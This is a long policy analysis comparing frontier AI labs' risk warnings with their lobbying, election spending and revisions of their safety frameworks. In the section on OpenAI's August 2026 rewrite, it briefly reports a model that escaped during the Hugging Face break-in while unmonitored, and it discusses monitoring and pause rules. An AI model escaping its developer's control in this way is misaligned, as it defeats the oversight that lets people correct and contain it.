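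Most of the antitrust experts who answered a question from the US Chamber of Commerce in November opposed a formal exemption but welcomed guidance from regulators. The Justice Department can already tell companies whether it intends to challenge a proposed collaboration, but its answer would not prevent private lawsuits like this one. The state sponsors' appeal for a jointly negotiated framework would not protect labs that acted on it either. States can shield private agreements from federal antitrust law only through a clear policy that they actively supervise, and a joint statement by five legislators does not establish state policy or provide supervision.

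### How much the warnings changed

The labs' warnings strongly influenced government agendas in two cases. Sunak put extinction on a summit's agenda after meeting the labs' leaders, and US officials began planning to vet models within weeks of hearing about Mythos. In most other cases the effect was moderate at best, because officials were already working on the subject or were responding to ChatGPT or a break-in. US officials acted faster on specific claims about an existing model than on years of general warnings. This may be partly because they had seen much more capable systems by 2026.

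The warnings had a moderate effect on the content of law, mainly through the companies' documents and practices. California and New York required safety frameworks and risk reports after the labs had shown that they could produce them. Legislatures probably find it easier to require what companies already do, but this also means that these laws changed the leading labs' conduct less than they might seem to. The warnings have changed little on the most severe dangers. No American law limits recursive self-improvement or sets a speed for frontier development, and the SAFE AI Act, which would allow such limits, was still a discussion draft in December.

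The companies' warnings had a weak effect on enforcement, and often one the companies did not welcome. Amazon's report triggered the June withdrawal, and Anthropic's description of Mythos was part of the context. The European inquiries concern incidents that the companies disclosed, so those admissions provided evidence, but the inquiries would have been justified without any executive's prediction. Officials showed in June that they could remove a frontier model within hours, but they did so under a law written for exports and have not published the standards they would use next time.

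## Lobbying and election spending compared with the warnings

When legislators consider a particular rule, a company has to tell them whether it wants that rule passed, softened or dropped, and it may be bound by the result. Its letters and draft amendments, especially those it did not expect the public to read, are therefore better evidence of what it wants than its essays are.

### OpenAI and the EU's AI Act

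Perrigo (2023), in *OpenAI Lobbied the E.U. to Water Down AI Regulation*, published records of what OpenAI asked for while the EU was drafting the AI Act. In June 2022, three OpenAI employees told European Commission officials they worried that the Act would treat general-purpose systems as "high-risk", a category with strict duties on transparency, traceability and human oversight. That September, the company sent officials a seven-page white paper in which it argued that "By itself, GPT-3 is not a high-risk system", but acknowledged that customers might put it to high-risk uses.

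OpenAI wanted the EU to drop an amendment that would have classified a system as high-risk if people could mistake its text or images for human work. It asked for exemptions for some uses in education and hiring, such as drafting exam questions for a person to check. It also wanted to update models quickly for safety reasons without waiting for officials to assess the change.

The European Parliament's June 2023 version left out the disputed amendment and gave general-purpose models a shorter list of duties. "They got what they asked for," said Sarah Chander of the campaign group European Digital Rights. But Google and Microsoft had also lobbied for lighter duties on such models, so it is hard to say how much OpenAI's lobbying achieved.

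OpenAI sent the white paper eight months before Altman asked the Senate to require licences, and it concerned a much weaker model than the ones he warned about. Someone can fear superintelligence and still think that software for writing job descriptions needs little regulation. Altman's conduct in May 2023, the month of his Senate testimony, is harder to defend. He told reporters in London that OpenAI might "cease operating" in Europe if it could not comply with the Act, though he soon withdrew the threat. A Commission source also told Perrigo that OpenAI had not said in the 2022 meeting what good regulation would look like.

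### California's SB 1047

SB 1047, the California bill that Governor Newsom vetoed in 2024, was a fairer test because it dealt with the catastrophes the labs had described. OpenAI opposed it in a letter to Senator Scott Wiener dated August 21, 2024. Its chief strategy officer, Jason Kwon, wrote that the bill would slow innovation and drive engineers out of California, and that Congress should handle the national security risks of frontier AI. Wiener replied that OpenAI had not criticised any specific provision. He agreed that a federal law would be better but doubted that Congress would pass one.

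Fifteen months earlier, Altman had asked Congress for a licensing system that would have been stricter than SB 1047. With no federal bill close to passing, OpenAI was in practice choosing no binding rule over a moderate one, although a company can reasonably prefer one national rule to fifty state ones.

Google and Meta also opposed the bill. Anthropic wrote in July that it would support the bill only with amendments. It wanted the state to sue developers only after a catastrophe, not for poor precautions beforehand, and it objected to a new state agency. Legislators made many of the changes, and on August 21 Amodei told Newsom that the bill's benefits now probably outweighed its costs, though he was not certain. That was more support than any other leading lab gave. But the amendments made the bill a poorer match for Anthropic's warnings, because the threat of a lawsuit after a disaster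 does little to deter a company if the disaster would also destroy the company or the courts.

Amodei later explained his "mixed feelings" about SB 1047 in a footnote to his June 2026 essay. He wrote that Anthropic had learned from its own safety framework that requirements fixed in advance could take up 95% of compliance work yet matter very little, while missing some of the biggest risks. A company can revise its own policy much more easily than a legislature can revise a law. This is a serious argument for flexible rules, but it also serves the interests of any regulated company.

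The Carnegie Endowment (2025) attributed the later bills' focus on transparency partly to the controversy over SB 1047, and noted that those bills dropped the SB 1047 provisions on developers' liability.

### Disclosure laws and federal pre-emption

Anthropic endorsed California's next bill, SB 53, shortly before the legislature passed it in September 2025. Trade groups whose members include Google and Meta opposed it unless legislators amended it. Anthropic wanted later rules to require more detail about companies' tests and let regulators update the requirements. In August, OpenAI had asked Newsom to treat developers as complying with state rules if they had signed the EU's code of practice or a federal safety agreement.

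Anthropic was initially less enthusiastic about New York's RAISE Act. In June 2025 its co-founder Jack Clark called the bill too broad and said it might hurt smaller companies, although Anthropic had taken no official position. Amodei's 2026 essay lists RAISE among the laws that Anthropic helped to pass. That description fits the amended version better, and OpenAI also welcomed the amended version.

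Illinois then added independent audits in SB 315. In July 2026, OpenAI's chief global affairs officer praised all three states for agreeing on the same core elements (Lehane, 2026, *The US is advancing AI safety through state and federal action*). He wanted other states to copy them without adding more, warned of "policy creep", and argued that states should leave highly technical reviews to federal experts. The Information's *Anthropic Splits From Google, OpenAI Over State AI Safety Bill* reported a disagreement over a Massachusetts proposal to go further by making large developers hire outside evaluators every four months. Lehane's argument counts against such a bill, while Anthropic had proposed something similar for the whole country.

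The labs also disagreed about pre-emption, in which federal law overrides state law. In 2025 the House of Representatives voted for a ten-year moratorium on states enforcing most AI laws. The Financial Times reported that lobbyists for Google, Meta and Microsoft urged the Senate to agree. OpenAI had separately asked the White House for relief from state rules. Amodei opposed the moratorium in The New York Times, and the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove it. A lab that wanted only to escape regulation would have welcomed the moratorium, so Amodei's opposition is good evidence that his public position was sincere.

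### Amodei's "Policy on the AI Exponential"

On June 10, 2026, Amodei, in *Policy on the AI Exponential*, argued that disclosure was no longer enough. Companies and officials had seen in Mythos, he wrote, that AI could threaten banks and critical infrastructure, and biological risks might soon follow. He took the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), which certifies aircraft, as his model. Outside experts would test the most powerful models for four dangers:

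- cyberattacks
- biological weapons
- loss of control of AI systems
- automated research that could make the other three worse

Under Amodei's proposals, the government could block or reverse the release of a model that posed an unacceptable risk in one of these areas, with protections against political favouritism. He added that stricter rules might become necessary if AI came to resemble nuclear material more than aeroplanes. Axios judged that the proposals went far beyond anything under serious consideration in Washington.

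In the framework that accompanied the essay, Anthropic (2026) proposed covering only developers that train models with more than 10^25 operations and either earn more than $500 million a year from AI or spend more than $1 billion a year on AI research and development. These companies would have to publish a risk report at least every six months, hire an independent evaluator, protect their models from theft and report serious incidents within 15 days. Fines would rise with global revenue.

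Anthropic was less definite about the power to block models. Its options included one in which the agency could act only by suing, and it suggested that policymakers might start with a lighter version. It also did not ask for the outside evaluation to happen before each release. Under this framework a lab could release a model first and face penalties later, whereas an airline can't carry passengers on a new type of aircraft until the FAA has certified it.

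### OpenAI's blueprint

Eight days before Amodei's essay, OpenAI published *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026). It proposed that the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), the federal AI testing body, evaluate the most capable models before release, once it had the staff and expertise. CAISI would recommend safeguards but could not block a release, and if it missed its deadline, the developer could release the model without penalty. OpenAI also supported annual audits, whistleblower protection and liability for severe harm. Once this system was in place, Congress would override state laws on the same frontier risks.

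In *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI*, an analysis for the Institute for Security and Technology, Khan (2026) objects that the mandatory evaluation is closer to advice. Developers would have to publish CAISI's findings and their own responses, which might embarrass a company into waiting. But publicity and lawsuits cannot undo a catastrophe, and developers would face the least scrutiny when CAISI was busiest. Khan also warns that Congress could cancel working state laws years before the federal tests exist. She acknowledges that OpenAI's design addresses a legitimate concern by not giving a single government office control over what companies may publish. The design is still a large retreat from the licences Altman requested in 2023.

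### Anthropic's leaked bill

In October, Politico published a draft federal bill that Anthropic had been circulating to congressional offices. According to Hashim's *Anthropic's weak AI bill undermines its 'safety first' approach* (2026), the Commerce Department would have to persuade a federal court before it could block a model, and the court would not defer to the department or the independent evaluators. The court would have to consider how blocking the model would harm the developer, its users and the public, but the draft did not require it to consider the harm from allowing the release. CNA's *Anthropic quietly pitches its own AI safety Bill to US lawmakers* (2026) reported that the risk would have to be foreseeable and imminent, and exceed SB 53's thresholds for casualties or damage.

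| | OpenAI's blueprint, June | Anthropic's framework, June | Anthropic's draft bill, October |
|---|---|---|---|
| Outside evaluation | By the government, before release | Regular, by an independent evaluator, with licensing an option | By evaluators who certify themselves |
| Power to block a model | None | Several options, through an agency or a court | Only through a court, for an imminent risk |
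| State laws on frontier AI | Overridden | Overridden only by a federal law at least as strict as the framework | Overridden, and states could not suspend a model over catastrophic risk |

The draft was weaker than the framework on all three points. It would let evaluators certify themselves, which the lawyer Charlie Bullock said would make them compete to offer "the least bothersome audits available at the lowest possible price point". Under the draft, the Commerce Department could never set standards for evaluators or for what counts as a safe model. A year earlier, Anthropic had said that regulators should be able to update rules as AI advanced. Hashim did find the draft stronger than the rival FRONTIER Act on company security, and credited it with covering containment failures and automated AI research.

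Anthony Cimino, Anthropic's head of federal affairs, replied that the text put the June ideas into legislative language at policymakers' request and left out some things the company wanted. He said Amodei's September proposals on pacing were too new to include. Stanciuc (2026) reported in *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash* that Cimino also admitted the pre-emption language was imprecise and that Anthropic promised to revise it. Mowshowitz (2026) answered in *Anthropic Does Not Understand Why Its Draft Bill Was Unacceptable and Troubling* that when a company circulates a bill, lawmakers treat it as the company's request.

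Mowshowitz is right about how lawmakers read such drafts. Cimino's explanation may account for the missing pacing rules, but it doesn't explain why the draft gave regulators less power than Anthropic had proposed in June. The forced withdrawal of Fable and Mythos that month is a more likely reason, since it gave Anthropic direct experience of an official using emergency powers against it. Anthropic's fear of arbitrary treatment was reasonable, but the draft would also have protected less careful developers.

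Neither company's proposal met the minimum that Americans for Responsible Innovation (2026) and other advocacy groups set out for the Senate on September 16. The groups wanted binding safety standards set by the government, mandatory independent audits, and no federal law that replaced strong state laws with weaker ones.

### Do the proposals favour large labs?

Critics such as David Sacks and Eric Miller accuse Anthropic of seeking rules that only large companies could afford. Amodei's reply, that Anthropic tries to slow frontier companies and spare smaller ones, fits the thresholds in the June framework well. A ten-person start-up would be exempt, and so would a company with $100 million in revenue and a modest research budget. The latter could still fall under the federal draft that became the FRONTIER Act, which in draft form covered frontier developers with more than $50 million in revenue,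 according to the Future of Privacy Forum's *Frontier AI Goes Federal*. Anthropic's computing threshold is a tenth of California's, but a developer must also meet the financial test, so the lower threshold mostly covers more models from large companies.

Companies just above the threshold have more reason to complain. A $50 million testing programme would take 10% of a company's revenue if it brings in $500 million a year, but would barely affect Anthropic's finances. Anthropic would also have little new to do, because it already publishes safety frameworks, system cards and risk reports.

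Developers of open models would be at a disadvantage too. Evaluators would judge how dangerous a model is with its safeguards working, but anyone who downloads an open model can remove its safeguards. A closed model could therefore pass while an equally capable open model failed, though that would reflect a real difference in risk.

Some parts of the framework would hurt Anthropic more than most of its rivals. Fines would grow with its revenue, and an order to withdraw a popular model would cost it more than it would cost a company with few customers. Anthropic also proposed that complying with federal rules should not protect developers from liability under state law. A company trying only to burden its competitors would have left these provisions out.

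It is harder to clear OpenAI of the charge because it gave no numerical threshold. Khan says its proposed audits and evaluations could act as a "tollbooth" for a start-up trying to reach the frontier. OpenAI also wants CAISI to work with the labs on measuring recursive self-improvement, which would give the companies a say in what counts as dangerous. CAISI can hardly avoid consulting them, since they have much of the expertise, but Khan recommends that CAISI publish its methods and keep the final decision.

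### Lobbying budgets and the midterm elections

In federal disclosures, OpenAI reported spending about $260,000 on lobbying in 2023 and $1.76 million in 2024, while Anthropic reported $280,000 and $720,000 for the same years. Meta spent more than $24 million in 2024. Companies must name the bills they lobby on but not the side they take, so these totals can't show whether a lab sought stricter or weaker rules.

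The sides are clearer in election spending. AI companies, executives and investors gave more than $180 million to political groups ahead of the 2026 midterms, according to Campaign Legal Center's *The AI Industry’s Influence Operation* (2026). Much of the money went to two rival networks of super PACs, committees that can spend unlimited amounts on elections as long as they don't coordinate with candidates. OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, and investors in the company funded one network, Leading the Future, which planned to spend $125 million electing supporters of lighter regulation, according to Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic Pledges $20 Million to Candidates Who Favor AI Safety* (2026). The other network, Public First, backs candidates who want stronger safeguards.

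| Donor | Recipient | Amount |
|---|---|---|
| Greg Brockman | Leading the Future | $25 million |
| Anthropic | Public First Action, a non-profit tied to the Public First super PACs | $40 million |
| Dario Amodei | Public First | $1 million |
| Amodei and five Anthropic employees together | Public First | More than $2.2 million |

The last figure comes from a Bloomberg report summarised in InternetUA's *Anthropic та OpenAI інвестують майже $30 млн у виборчий процес у США* (2026). In its July announcement, Anthropic (2026) said that Public First Action could use the company's two gifts only for public education and policy work, not to influence elections. That restriction has limited effect if the gifts free other donors' money for campaigns.

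The most revealing contest was the New York Democratic primary in which Alex Bores, the state legislator who wrote the RAISE Act, ran for Congress. In *AI Tried to Buy the Midterms*, Sledge (2026) calculated from federal records that the two networks spent $21.3 million supporting or opposing him, 42% of their total spending on primaries. Bores lost in June. That month, OpenAI named the RAISE Act in its blueprint as part of the foundation for a national law, while its president, Brockman, was a leading donor to the network that had opposed Bores. Brockman gave the money as an individual, but a legislator considering a similar bill would probably have given more weight to Bores's defeat than to OpenAI's praise.

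Both networks mostly avoided competitive races in the general election. By October 26 Leading the Future had spent $7.4 million on general-election races and still had $34 million, according to Bot Mutiny's *Leading the Future AI Super PAC* (2026). Stan's *Greg Brockman backs out of a second $25m donation* (2026) reported that Brockman had told staff he did not plan to give a second $25 million, calling the matter "so much of a distraction". He may have changed his mind about regulation, or the donations may have become embarrassing as OpenAI's own warnings grew stronger. Most of the Republicans AI super PACs supported lost in November, according to Stan's *AI super PACs’ biggest general election bet lost in South Carolina* (2026).

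### Each lab's lobbying against its warnings

OpenAI's lobbying has been weaker than its warnings. It has described extinction-level danger since its founding, yet it opposed SB 1047 and in 2026 proposed an evaluator that could not block a release. But it has moved towards binding rules since 2024. *AI risk warnings belie lack of consensus in Congress* (Gold and Wu, 2026) reports that in mid-September OpenAI gave the most support to bipartisan talks in the Senate Commerce Committee. OpenAI's blueprint also predates Altman and Brockman's November call for limits on superintelligence. A good test of that call will be whether OpenAI supports the limits the SAFE AI Act would allow.

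Anthropic has usually asked for stricter rules than its competitors have, and from SB 53 until the summer of 2026 its positions roughly matched its warnings. The amendments it requested to SB 1047 and its leaked bill were both weaker than its warnings. Amodei asked for much more in his November outline, including speed limits, so a revised bill should show whether the company will lobby for his proposals or for the weaker ones in the leaked bill.

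Google appears to lobby for weaker rules than Demis Hassabis's warnings would suggest, since it opposed SB 1047 and supported the moratorium on state AI laws. But it lobbies largely through trade groups, so its own position on many provisions is hard to establish. Microsoft called for licensing of highly capable models in May 2023, after lobbying in Brussels for lighter duties on the companies that build them. Its public record on the later state bills is too limited for a firm judgement.

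Meta's lobbying has been the most consistent with its public statements, because it plays down catastrophic risk and opposes most rules intended to prevent it. In July 2025 it refused to sign the EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI, which OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Microsoft signed. Elon Musk publicly supported SB 1047 although it would have applied to his own lab, xAI. That matched his warnings, but it was only one bill, and xAI signed only the safety chapter of the EU code.

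## Written safety commitments, their revisions and how far they were kept

The leading labs wrote safety rules for themselves years before any legislature required them to. A published rule lets outsiders compare what a lab does with what it promised, and see which promises the lab drops when it revises the rule.

### From an admitted danger to a rule

Suppose a lab admits that its models might one day help an untrained person make a biological weapon. To turn that admission into a rule, the lab first describes the ability precisely enough to test for it. Testers then try to get the model to show the ability, often with its safeguards switched off, and compare the results with a capability threshold. If the model reaches the threshold, the lab must add safeguards before going further, such as filters on the model's answers and better protection for its weights (the numbers a thief would need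 to copy it). If the lab can't add them in time, it must stop. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* found conditions for halting both development and deployment in the three earliest frameworks, from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind.

The tests are the weakest part of this process. A model that completes a dangerous task clearly has the ability, but a model may fail only because its testers didn't think of the right approach. Models also improve between tests.

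In its first policy, from September 2023, Anthropic tried to allow for this with a safety margin. It planned to test after every fourfold increase in effective compute, a measure of training that counts better algorithms as well as more hardware. It aimed for tests that would give a warning at *C*/6, where *C* is the effective compute at which a model becomes dangerous. In the worst case, Anthropic would test a model just before *C*/6, and the next test would come at 4 × *C*/6, or about 0.67*C*, which is still a third below the dangerous level.

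In October 2024, Anthropic used its public log of revisions to admit several lapses (Anthropic, 2026). It had not designed its tests in one domain to establish the margin, and it could not yet predict capabilities well enough to be confident in any margin. Some tests lacked basic techniques for drawing out a model's full ability, so they might have understated the danger. It had also finished its latest round of tests three days after a three-month deadline. Anthropic judged that these lapses posed at most minimal risk, which is plausible, and the public knows about them only because the company reported them. It responded to the missed deadline by extending the interval to six months, because it thought rushed tests were worse than infrequent ones.

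### Anthropic's promise to pause

Anthropic built its first Responsible Scaling Policy around "AI Safety Levels", modelled on the biosafety levels that laboratories use for dangerous germs. Each level had its own safeguards. The company promised to pause training or delay release whenever it became able to build stronger models before it could put the next level's safeguards in place. It allowed an exception only in an extreme emergency, such as a rogue state racing towards imminent catastrophe, and only after consulting governments.

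Anthropic widened that exception a year later, in a footnote to version 2.0. It might lower its safeguards if another developer was about to pass a threshold without equivalent ones, because Anthropic would then be adding little to the total risk. If it did, it would have to acknowledge the danger publicly and press the US government to regulate.

Anthropic replaced the whole structure with version 3.0 on February 24, 2026. The new policy opens with recommendations for the industry, which Anthropic does not promise to follow alone. Anthropic itself commits mainly to publishing a Frontier Safety Roadmap, which lists its safety goals, and regular Risk Reports on its models. Outsiders must review some of these reports. An appendix covers competitors. TIME reported that Anthropic promised to match or exceed its rivals' safety efforts, and to delay development if its leaders believed both that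 it led the race and that the risk of catastrophe was significant.

| Version | If Anthropic's safeguards are not ready | If rivals are less careful |
|---|---|---|
| 1.0, September 2023 | Pause training or delay release | Relax the rules only in an extreme emergency |
| 2.0, October 2024 | Pause training or delay release | May lower safeguards, after admitting the risk publicly |
| 3.0, February 2026 | No automatic pause; report the risk | Match or exceed rivals; delay only if ahead and the risk is significant |

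The last condition is hard to meet because a lab in a close race can always doubt that it is ahead, and its own leaders decide whether the condition is met.

Anthropic told Business Insider that it had dropped the pause because of "heightened competition" and a lack of effective regulation, according to Firstpost's *Anthropic no longer bound by its own AI safety pauses*. In its announcement, Anthropic (2026) presented the new policy as a way to keep what had worked and make its decisions more transparent. It argued that test results were often ambiguous, which made it hard to convince outsiders that a threshold mattered. It also argued that no company could reach the highest levels of security without help.

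The revision log supports the point about ambiguity. On February 10, two weeks before the rewrite, Anthropic wrote that Claude Opus 4.6 had not crossed its threshold for automating AI research, but that ruling this out was getting harder and was more subjective than it would like. Crossing the threshold would have obliged the company to make a detailed case that it had dealt with the main risks from misaligned models. The old policy was therefore becoming unworkable at about the time Anthropic might soon have had to make that case, and the log can't show which mattered more in the decision to rewrite it.

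Critics mostly objected to the idea that the promise had always depended on other companies. One participant in *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, a LessWrong forum discussion, recalled Anthropic employees saying the policy might change as they learned more, but never that it applied only if rivals adopted something similar. Mowshowitz, in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, wrote that the company had abandoned many commitments, including one not to proceed when doing so would be dangerous. Holden Karnofsky, who argued for the change inside Anthropic, thinks making such specific commitments was a mistake and prefers aspirational goals. He joined the company after it had made those commitments.

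The critics are right about the 2023 text, whose only exception was much narrower than ordinary competition. Anthropic amended the policy openly and had always reserved the right to do so, so this was more a withdrawn promise than a secretly broken one. But a promise to pause matters mainly when rivals are close, because a lab with a long lead loses little by pausing. Competition was also the most predictable reason for wanting to abandon the promise. Anyone who treated the 2023 policy as a costly signal now has reason to give less weight to later promises of this kind, including those Amodei made in November.

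Smaller revisions can matter too. On May 14, 2025, Anthropic changed a footnote so that its third-level security standard no longer covered sophisticated insiders. Eight days later it released Claude Opus 4, the first model it protected under that standard. Anthropic called the change minor, but it meant the company never had to show that it could stop a skilled employee from stealing the model.

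Anthropic had described its threshold for automated AI research as AI compressing two years of progress into one. In April 2026, it clarified that this meant doubling the overall pace of progress in AI capabilities rather than the productivity of its researchers. If the threshold had referred to researcher productivity, the jump in coding output that Anthropic reported two months later would have made it hard to deny that its models had crossed it.

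Some later changes gave outsiders more power. Since version 3.2 of the policy, the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a body of people without a financial stake in Anthropic, can request an outside review of a Risk Report and must approve the company's choice of reviewers. Anthropic also stated that it remained free to pause whenever it saw fit. The policy therefore allowed the November training delay but did not require it.

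### OpenAI's clause about rivals

OpenAI (2023) called its first Preparedness Framework a "living document". The framework rated models low, medium, high or critical in four categories of danger. OpenAI would not release a model that was still rated high after it had added safeguards, and would stop developing one that was still rated critical.

The second version of OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) keeps only the top two levels, High and Critical, and tracks three categories: biological and chemical weapons, cyberattacks, and AI that improves itself. Before release, a High model needs safeguards that "sufficiently minimize" the risk of severe harm. A Critical model also needs them during development, and OpenAI must halt work on it until it has specified those safeguards. An internal Safety Advisory Group examines the evidence, OpenAI's leaders decide, and a board committee oversees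 them.

OpenAI dropped persuasion from the list because it did not fit the new definition of severe harm. It had defined critical persuasion as the ability to convince almost anyone to act against their own interests. Mowshowitz's *OpenAI Preparedness Framework 2.0* found OpenAI's reason unconvincing and argued that the company still has a responsibility of its own, even if society has to adapt to persuasive AI.

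AI Lab Watch, a more favourable critic, thought the second version was clearly better than the first. In *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, it said the new version explained more sensibly how tests and safeguards fit together and now covered misaligned models used inside the company. But the framework did not specify how sure OpenAI had to be that a safeguard worked, so OpenAI's leaders could decide at the time what "sufficiently" meant. Without that standard, AI Lab Watch concluded, the framework "isn't much of a commitment".

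The clause about rivals in OpenAI's *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (2025) drew the most attention. The company said it might adjust its requirements if another frontier developer released a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. It would first confirm that the danger in the world had really changed, then publicly acknowledge the adjustment, check that the adjustment did not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm, and keep its own safeguards stronger than the rival's.

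This is reasonable for one company considered alone. If anyone can already get dangerous help from a careless rival's model, OpenAI prevents little harm by withholding its own. But every company can use the same argument. Suppose, using invented numbers, that the first unprotected model raises the yearly chance of a catastrophe from 1% to 3%, and each later one adds 0.2 percentage points. Each later developer can truthfully say that it adds little, yet ten of them together add 2 points, as much as the first.

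OpenAI does not appear to have used the clause. The clause is still weaker than Anthropic's 2023 promise and close to Anthropic's 2024 footnote, which most readers overlooked.

### Google DeepMind's framework

Google DeepMind published its Frontier Safety Framework in May 2024 and a third version in September 2025. The company tests its models for signs that they are approaching thresholds it calls "critical capability levels." According to *All the lab's AI safety plans*, when tests find such signs, the company writes a response plan, which internal bodies such as its AGI Safety Council review and approve.

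In the third version, Google DeepMind added a threshold for models that could manipulate people on a large scale, five months after OpenAI had removed persuasion from the dangers it tracked. The two companies had looked at much the same evidence, so the choice of which dangers to track depends partly on judgement. Google DeepMind also extended its safety reviews to large internal uses of models that might automate AI research, which addresses a danger that rules about public release would miss.

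Google DeepMind has faced fewer accusations of retreating from its commitments, partly because it promised less at the start. In 2024 it wrote that if its safeguards were not ready, it would either put development or deployment on hold or take additional precautions, so it always had an alternative to stopping. In February 2025 it added that its adoption of the framework might depend on whether other organisations adopted similar protocols.

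| | Anthropic, version 3.3 (May 2026) | OpenAI, version 2 (April 2025) | Google DeepMind, version 3 (September 2025) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Main dangers | Chemical and biological weapons, automated AI research, misalignment in high-stakes settings | Biological and chemical weapons, cyberattacks, self-improvement | Weapons of mass destruction, cyberattacks, manipulation, automated AI research, misalignment |
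| What a dangerous result leads to | Risk analysis and a decision | Safeguards before release, and during development if Critical | A response plan |
| Who decides | Company leaders; a trust can request outside review | Company leaders; a board committee oversees them | Internal councils |
| If rivals are less careful | Strictest measures are only recommendations to the industry | May adjust requirements, under four conditions | May not adopt all protocols |

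By February 2026, a single careless developer could give all three labs a reason to do less than they had planned. This is the competitive pressure the labs describe when they call for regulation, and it makes those calls more credible. It also makes their frameworks weakest when competition is most intense, which is when their leaders say the danger is greatest.

### The rewrite OpenAI announced in August 2026

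On August 18, after the Hugging Face break-in and OpenAI's separate warning about Astra, the company told reporters that it was rewriting the framework. Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* reported that OpenAI stressed the new measures were part of a general tightening as its models improved, not simply a reaction to the break-in.

The break-in exposed a gap that no capability threshold would have closed, because a rule based on an estimate of what a model can do fails when the estimate is too low. OpenAI had concentrated its monitoring on internal use of its frontier models and on their main training runs, which it considered riskiest, and had left out some other work in which models could use tools. According to Jakub Pachocki's account in *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* (Constantin, 2026), OpenAI was not monitoring the model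 that escaped because the company had underestimated it.

OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) more cautiously promised to "evolve" the framework to cover training as well as release. It also contains a rule more precise than any in the framework. If monitoring indicates that a model has probably crossed a critical security boundary, staff get an urgent alert and are expected to pause the activity unless they can establish within 30 minutes that it is a false alarm. An outside auditor could check the logs to see whether staff followed this rule.

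OpenAI does not appear to have published the new framework by early December. Its *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, dated September 28, says labs should have to produce structured safety documentation before continuing any frontier reinforcement learning run. Ideally this would be a safety case, an evidence-based argument of the kind aircraft makers and nuclear operators use. OpenAI offered only initial guidelines and said it was still working on a framework. Its *Managing frontier AI risk*, dated November 18, outlines safeguards for research, internal use and public release. Both documents describe good practice, but neither replaces the rule about when OpenAI has to stop.

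On September 1, two weeks after announcing the rewrite, OpenAI was still using the 2025 framework. In *Path to Astra* (2026), it confirmed that Astra was Critical and judged its safeguards good enough for release under that framework. Its partial pause on Astra work in August arguably satisfied the requirement to halt until it had specified adequate safeguards. But OpenAI was still writing the standard while testing Astra against it, and outsiders can't tell whether it set the passing threshold before it saw the results.

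It is also somewhat unclear who applies the framework. The Financial Times reported that OpenAI had disbanded its preparedness team in July. OpenAI disputed this and said the team remained (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI preparedness team*).

### An audit of the White House commitments

Frameworks are hard to audit because companies write their own terms and hold most of the evidence. The voluntary commitments the White House obtained in 2023 are easier to compare, since many companies agreed to nearly the same text. In *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?*, Wang, Huang and colleagues (2025) scored 16 companies on all eight commitments. Fifteen of the companies signed in 2023, and Apple joined in July 2024.

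The researchers divided the eight commitments into 30 yes-or-no indicators, each a phrase quoted from the text. Two of them independently scored every company on every indicator. They agreed on 363 of the 480 judgements (75.6%), and the whole team settled the rest by discussion. They accepted as evidence only what companies had published about themselves by the end of 2024.

| Company | Score |
|---|---|
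| OpenAI | 83.3% |
| Anthropic | 80.0% |
| Google | 76.7% |
| Microsoft | 73.3% |
| Amazon and Meta | 66.7% each |
| Average of all 16 | 53.3% |
| Apple (lowest) | 13.3% |

The six highest-scoring companies were the six members of the Frontier Model Forum. They averaged 74.4%, while the other ten averaged 40.7%. Two of the companies that warn most loudly about AI came first, but Meta, whose leaders have dismissed the idea that AI could cause human extinction, also scored well above average. A company's size and experience with public documentation probably explain its rank at least as well as its belief in the danger does.

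Companies did worst on protecting model weights, where 11 of the 16 scored zero. Wang and colleagues give the average as 17% in their abstract and 22.9% in their results, but only the lower figure is consistent with the rest of the paper. Each company could earn one point on each of three indicators, so the maximum total was 48. OpenAI, Anthropic and Microsoft earned two points each, and only Google and Amazon also scored above zero. If Google and Amazon earned one point each, the total is 8 out of 48, or 17%. An average of 22.9% would require 11 points, which is impossible if no company got full marks.

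Companies averaged 34.4% on reporting flaws through bounties and similar schemes. At the other extreme, they averaged 92.2% on labelling AI-generated sound and images, but half of them made no models that generate either and so met the commitment by default. The eight that did averaged 83.9%, still the best result for any commitment.

A score of zero means the researchers found no public evidence, so a company with excellent but secret security would score zero. Some secrecy is sensible, because a detailed account of how a lab guards its weights would help a thief. A score can also be too high. The researchers gave Meta the point for protecting children because of its work with child-safety organisations, although encryption on its platforms hides abuse from investigators. They also didn't try to measure whether a practice worked or whether a company had adopted it because of the commitment.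 OpenAI's 83% therefore measures how much it published that matched the text of the commitments, and is little evidence of how much safer its models became.

### Seoul and the Future of Life Institute's grades

The sixteen companies that made the Seoul commitments had until the next summit, in Paris in February 2025, to publish their safety frameworks. Four more companies joined later. By METR's count, twelve of the twenty had published a framework by the end of 2025. The eight that had not included IBM, Samsung and Zhipu. Several of those eight weren't training models near the frontier, so the lack of a framework mattered less in their case. Elon Musk's xAI published a draft in time for the Paris summit and finished the final version in August, about three months after its own deadline.

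In the Seoul text, the signatories also promised "not to develop or deploy a model or system at all" if they could not keep the risks below their own thresholds. The leading labs rarely mention this promise now. It makes no exception for cases where rivals are less careful. Anthropic's 2026 policy and OpenAI's clause are both hard to reconcile with it, although each company sets its own thresholds and could comply with the wording by raising them. No government has tried to hold a signatory to the promise, but in August 2025, 60 British parliamentarians accused Google of breaking its Seoul commitments by releasing Gemini 2.5 Pro before publishing details of the safety tests. Google published a model card some weeks after the release and said it was honouring its commitments.

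The Future of Life Institute, which organised the 2023 pause letter, asks independent experts to grade companies. In its December 2025 index, eight reviewers used 35 indicators in six areas. Anthropic and OpenAI got a C+ and Google DeepMind a C. Meta, xAI, Z.ai (formerly Zhipu) and DeepSeek got a D, and Alibaba a D−. No company scored above a D for existential safety, the area that covers plans for controlling systems more capable than people.

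Meta scored 67% in one audit and a D in the other largely because the audits measured different things. Wang and colleagues gave credit for publishing evidence of an effort, while the institute's reviewers assessed whether the effort was adequate. A sceptic can reasonably discount the institute's grades, because it campaigns against racing towards superintelligence and its reviewers exercise judgement. The ranking of the companies is more reliable, because the top three were the same in both studies that covered them.

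### METR's review of Anthropic's Risk Report

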